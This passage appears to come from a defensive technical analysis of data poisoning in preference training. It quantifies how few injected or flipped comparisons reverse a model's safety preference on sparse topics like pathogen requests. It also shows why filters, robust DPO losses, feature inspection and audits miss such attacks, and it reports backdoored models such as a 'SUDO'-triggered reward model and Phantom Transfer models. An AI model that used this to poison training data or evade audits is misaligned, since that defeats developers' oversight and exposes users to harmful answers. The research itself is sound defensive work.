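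Many filters treat items that the model fits badly as suspicious, but after a successful attack this can remove correct labels. In the counting model's area of 50 comparisons, 45 honest labels favour the safe response. If an attacker injects 100 comparisons that favour the unsafe one, the trained model's loss is 1.20 on each of those 45 correct labels and 0.36 on each false one. A filter that deletes the items with the highest loss would delete the correct labels first.

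Jagielski's team tested TRIM, a filter that repeatedly drops the items with the highest loss and retrains. They made an artificial dataset of three groups with 20 points each and added 30 false points to one group. TRIM wrongly flagged the real points in that group as the attack, and removing them made the model's bias worse.

### The 2020 impossibility proof

The same 2020 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, some attacks of this kind are impossible to defend against. The data consists of $k$ non-overlapping groups, and the learner knows which group each item belongs to. For each group, the learner uses only the labels in that group and picks whichever of two labels makes fewer errors there.

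The attacker finds the smallest of the $k$ groups, which holds at most $n/k$ of the $n$ items, and adds a copy of each of its items with the opposite label. The group would look the same if the copies were genuine and the originals were fake, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart and can do no better there than guess at random.

An attack often needs far fewer than $n/k$ false items, because real groups differ in size. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, fewer than $2\alpha n$ false items will almost always be enough. In the paper's example, with 1,000 items, five groups and a smallest share of 1%, this lowers the limit from 200 false items to 20. In the counting model's area of 50 comparisons, producing a tie takes 50 false comparisons if the attacker copies them all, but only 40 if every false label favours the unsafe response.

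The assumption that the learner uses only a group's own labels is strong, because it rules out the protection that a thinly covered area gets from comparisons on related subjects, which the counting model represented as effective coverage. Jagielski and colleagues cite Feldman's proof that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models do decide locally, and his conjecture that neural networks do too. Their experiments only partly support this, since some groups were much harder to corrupt than others.

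The proof also covers only automatic defences. The team suggests that people could get around it by carefully annotating a diverse validation set, but they would need to know which groups an attacker might choose. A defence therefore has to use information besides the area's own labels, such as who supplied them or which ones an expert has checked.

### More annotators and more verified comparisons

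If one annotator labels each comparison, a dishonest annotator decides the label every time. If three annotators vote, a single dishonest one succeeds only when at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time if honest labels are 90% correct.

Overlapping labels also show how often each annotator disagrees with the others, but this rate is another average that can hide corruption in a single topic. Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons and lies only on the five about pathogens changes their overall agreement rate by at most half a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between annotators.

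A limit on each contributor's share has to apply within each area, because a limit of 1% of the whole dataset would let one person label 1,000 comparisons, including all 50 in the small area. With a limit of five per person in that area, producing a tie by flipping labels would take at least four people working together. A per-person limit would not stop a data vendor or platform that handles the entire dataset. It may also be impractical for comparisons about pathogens, because few contractors are qualified to judge the answers.

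Adding honest comparisons works against any kind of attacker. The table shows how many injected comparisons would bring the area of 50 to a tie after each improvement, if verified labels are always correct.

| Improvement | Extra labels or checks | Injected comparisons for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| Check all 50 and correct the 5 wrong labels | 50 | 50 |
| Add two annotators per comparison and take a vote | 100 | About 47 |
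| Add 100 ordinary comparisons | 100 | 120 |
| Add 100 verified comparisons | 100 | 140 |
| Add 450 ordinary comparisons | 450 | 400 |
| Add 360 verified comparisons | 360 | 400 |

Each verified comparison adds a full vote to the lead of correct labels over wrong ones, while an ordinary comparison adds 0.8 on average. Raising the attacker's count from 40 to 400 therefore takes 360 verified comparisons. If attackers cannot alter the verified labels, they can no longer reverse the preference with flips alone, because flipping all 45 correct labels among the original 50 would reduce the lead only from 400 to 310.

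Protecting 100 areas this way takes 36,000 verified comparisons, more than a third of the size of the original dataset, and protecting 2,000 takes 720,000. For agents, each comparison may require someone to read two long trajectories. To reduce this work, a developer can collect only 40 verified comparisons per area and count each one nine times in training, but then any mistake among them also counts nine times. The new comparisons must be about the thin area itself, because clean data just outside it may only confine the corruption to that area, where the developer is less likely to notice it.

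Thin areas are quick to inspect, which helps a defender. After 41 injections, the area contains 91 comparisons, and 46 of them favour the unsafe response. Suppose an expert checks ten at random and raises an alarm if at least four are wrong. The expert would detect the attack 85% of the time and raise a false alarm in a clean area of 50 comparisons 0.4% of the time. Inspecting 2,000 areas this way would take 20,000 checks and produce about eight false alarms, but a developer could start with the few dozen subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm.

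### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Ordinary training treats every label as genuine. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, modified the DPO loss to include a probability $\varepsilon$ that a given label is flipped. If the policy gives the recorded label a probability $p$ of being right, the chance of seeing that label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

and training makes this as large as possible. A second, much simpler model estimates $\varepsilon$ for each comparison from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the policy finds their text, and the difference between their implied rewards. A comparison with $\varepsilon=0.5$ has no effect on training. Above that, it pushes the policy toward the response marked as worse.

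Xu and colleagues tested this on real preference data with simulated label flips. On about 42,500 comparisons from a version of HH-RLHF, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO chose the better response 98.9% of the time with no added flips, but only 58.6% with 40% of labels flipped. With the new loss, accuracy at 40% flipped was still 98.8%. On UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, accuracy was 51.9% for DPO and 70.8% for the new loss.

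These flips were far easier to recognize than a targeted attack would be, because the simulation chose which labels to flip using features such as response length, and the estimator checked for patterns in length. An attacker who flips labels only on pathogen requests need not leave any such pattern, and none of the estimator's features describes the subject of a request. Adding a subject feature might not help much, because the estimator would have to learn how unreliable pathogen labels are from the corrupted labels themselves.

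Some older losses assume the same flip probability for every comparison. In the HH-RLHF experiment with 40% of labels flipped, two of them, cDPO and rDPO, reached 60.9% and 56.8%, close to ordinary DPO. The counting model suggests that a uniform correction can't prevent a local reversal. If a share $s$ of an area's labels favours the safe response, fitting the corrected formula gives that response a probability of

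$$p=\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which is above one half exactly when $s$ is. The attacker still needs 40 injected comparisons for a tie. Past that point the correction makes matters slightly worse. With $s=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, it lowers the safe response's probability from 30% to 25%.

The method of Xu and colleagues avoids this only if it gives false labels a higher $\varepsilon$ than honest ones in the same area. They prove that the estimator learns quickly, but the proof assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately. In a thin area under attack, the policy could do so only if related data or earlier training had taught it the right answer. Each of the certificates for DPO described earlier rules out only one target policy.

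### What filters remove

Deleting suspicious data before training is a more common approach. Jagielski and colleagues tried several filters on their group attacks and gave one of them, TRIM, the exact number of false items. With twice as many false items as honest ones, TRIM nearly eliminated the damage to the two worst-hit clusters of faces, where accuracy had dropped by 48 and 31 points, but in another cluster the drop grew from 24 points to 26. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group in the model's internal activity, found every false face in one test, but it discarded 25.7% of the training set and reduced the damage to the target cluster only from 22.2 points to 18.8.

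A filter that looks for isolated items is especially likely to discard rare honest data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested one such filter, EPIC, on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. When the model trained from scratch, EPIC removed about 20,000 images but caught fewer than 60 of the poisoned ones.

A filter like this could remove honest minority views from preference data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer another. Deleting the labels to which a model assigns lower probability would leave only the majority's, and a model trained on the remaining data would learn that answer as if all the annotators had preferred it.

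Filtering also puts rare safety data at risk. A model trained mainly to be helpful may assign low probability to refusals, so honest labels that favour refusing an unusual dangerous request could look like mistakes. If a filter deleted 20 of the 45 correct labels in the area with 50 comparisons, an attacker would need to inject 20 comparisons to produce a tie instead of 40.

Han and colleagues designed their own method to remove much less data. It starts with examples that an expert has verified. The main experiment used 22 of these, two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned images. The method uses a network trained on a separate dataset to measure how similar each remaining image is to the verified examples. It then averages the verified labels, giving more weight to more similar examples, and removes the image if the average leans toward poisoned.

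Against attacks without a trigger, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed only 1.5% to 2.0% of the data, although 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. In most cases the attack then failed completely. The method did less well on a dataset with 200 classes, where it found about half of the poisoned images. It also did less well against attacks with triggers, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

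In a separate test, the choice of verified examples greatly affected how many clean images the method removed. It removed about 180 to 220 when the verified set included clean images from every class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when the clean images in that set were picked at random. For preference data, this suggests that every thin area would need its own verified examples. At two per area, 2,000 areas would require 4,000. Without them, a single confirmed false label about pathogens could make every honest comparison on the subject look suspicious. Influence scores have the same weakness because they also need trusted comparisons from the area.

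The developer must also have found some of the poisoned items already, and these must resemble the rest. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poisoned items more varied, though this would probably make them less effective. Experts may not find any. In research that *SAGE* cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were still correct. A flipped label should be easier to spot, at least when one response is clearly better. All of *SAGE*'s experiments used altered images with correct labels, so it is unclear how well the method would work on comparisons.

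### Inspecting a reward model's features

A developer can also look inside the trained reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines one of the models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, which tends to prefer harmful responses when the prompt contains "SUDO". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which Shi's team also used to choose flips in *SAFER*, to break the model's internal activity into 16,384 features. They then trained a small classifier to recognize when the trigger had reversed the model's preference.

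On held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time with these features and 54.3% of the time with the model's raw activity, compared with about 50% for guessing. To help repair the model, the researchers suppressed the 200 features that "SUDO" increased most. This restored the right preference in 95.1% of the triggered comparisons that the model had been getting wrong, and kept it in 95.6% of ordinary ones.

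These results depend on knowing the trigger, because both methods learn from examples with and without it. The paper reports no test on a new trigger, but it does report tests on other changes that reverse preferences. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when the test responses were reworded by a different model from the one used in training. For misleading comments added to the responses, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the wording of the comments was new.

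Corruption on a natural topic would be harder to find this way. The topic itself is the trigger, so there is no clean version of a pathogen request to compare with a triggered one. The poisoned model was also trained on data in which 10% of the comparisons were false. A few dozen false labels might not change any feature recognizably, especially if the autoencoder saw too few pathogen requests to learn a feature for them.

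### Audits of the finished model

Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as filtering the dataset, because filters failed against *Phantom Transfer*. None of the four main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned items, about the same rate at which they flagged clean ones. One was an AI judge that had been given the target and an exact description of the attack. GPT-4.1 trained on the data this judge had filtered still named Catholicism as its favourite 66% of the time, compared with 64% after random deletion. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered this only to 44%. The same sort of judge caught every poisoned item in several ordinary attacks, so the failure was not simply due to badly made filters.

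The team then audited the trained models by asking them four questions, including what their favourite thing was and where their loyalty lay, and GPT-5 judged whether something seemed wrong. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model interrogates another and a third scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on whether it needs attention. The standard attack made models favour Ronald Reagan, while the backdoor made them favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

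| Model | Questioning, standard attack | Questioning, backdoor | Petri, standard attack | Petri, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Direct questioning detected the standard attack every time, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of audits of the clean model. It seldom revealed what was wrong. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of audits of any model, and never for two of the four models. Questioning mostly failed against the backdoor, and it never identified the behaviour as a backdoor. For both attacks, Petri's scores for poisoned models were close to those for the clean one. A third method, in which the model continued an answer that began with words such as "My loyalty is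 to", gave mixed results.

These models learned from supervised fine-tuning data, and the standard attack changed their preferences in general, so a broad question could expose it. False labels about pathogens might change only answers about pathogens, and an auditor would miss this without asking about them. If 0.05% of requests concerned pathogens, an auditor drawing requests at random would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one about pathogens.

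A targeted audit needs far fewer requests. If the corrupted model gives a harmful answer to one pathogen request in ten, 30 such requests have a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The developer can also test the reward model by having it score a safe and a harmful answer to each request. This could reveal a reversed preference even if the policy never writes the harmful answer.

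Such tests are practical for dangers that developers already know about. But an agent may encounter combinations of tools that nobody thought to test, and these are also the most likely to lack honest comparisons. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This might reveal a change without requiring the auditor to guess what to ask, but they did not test it against their attack.
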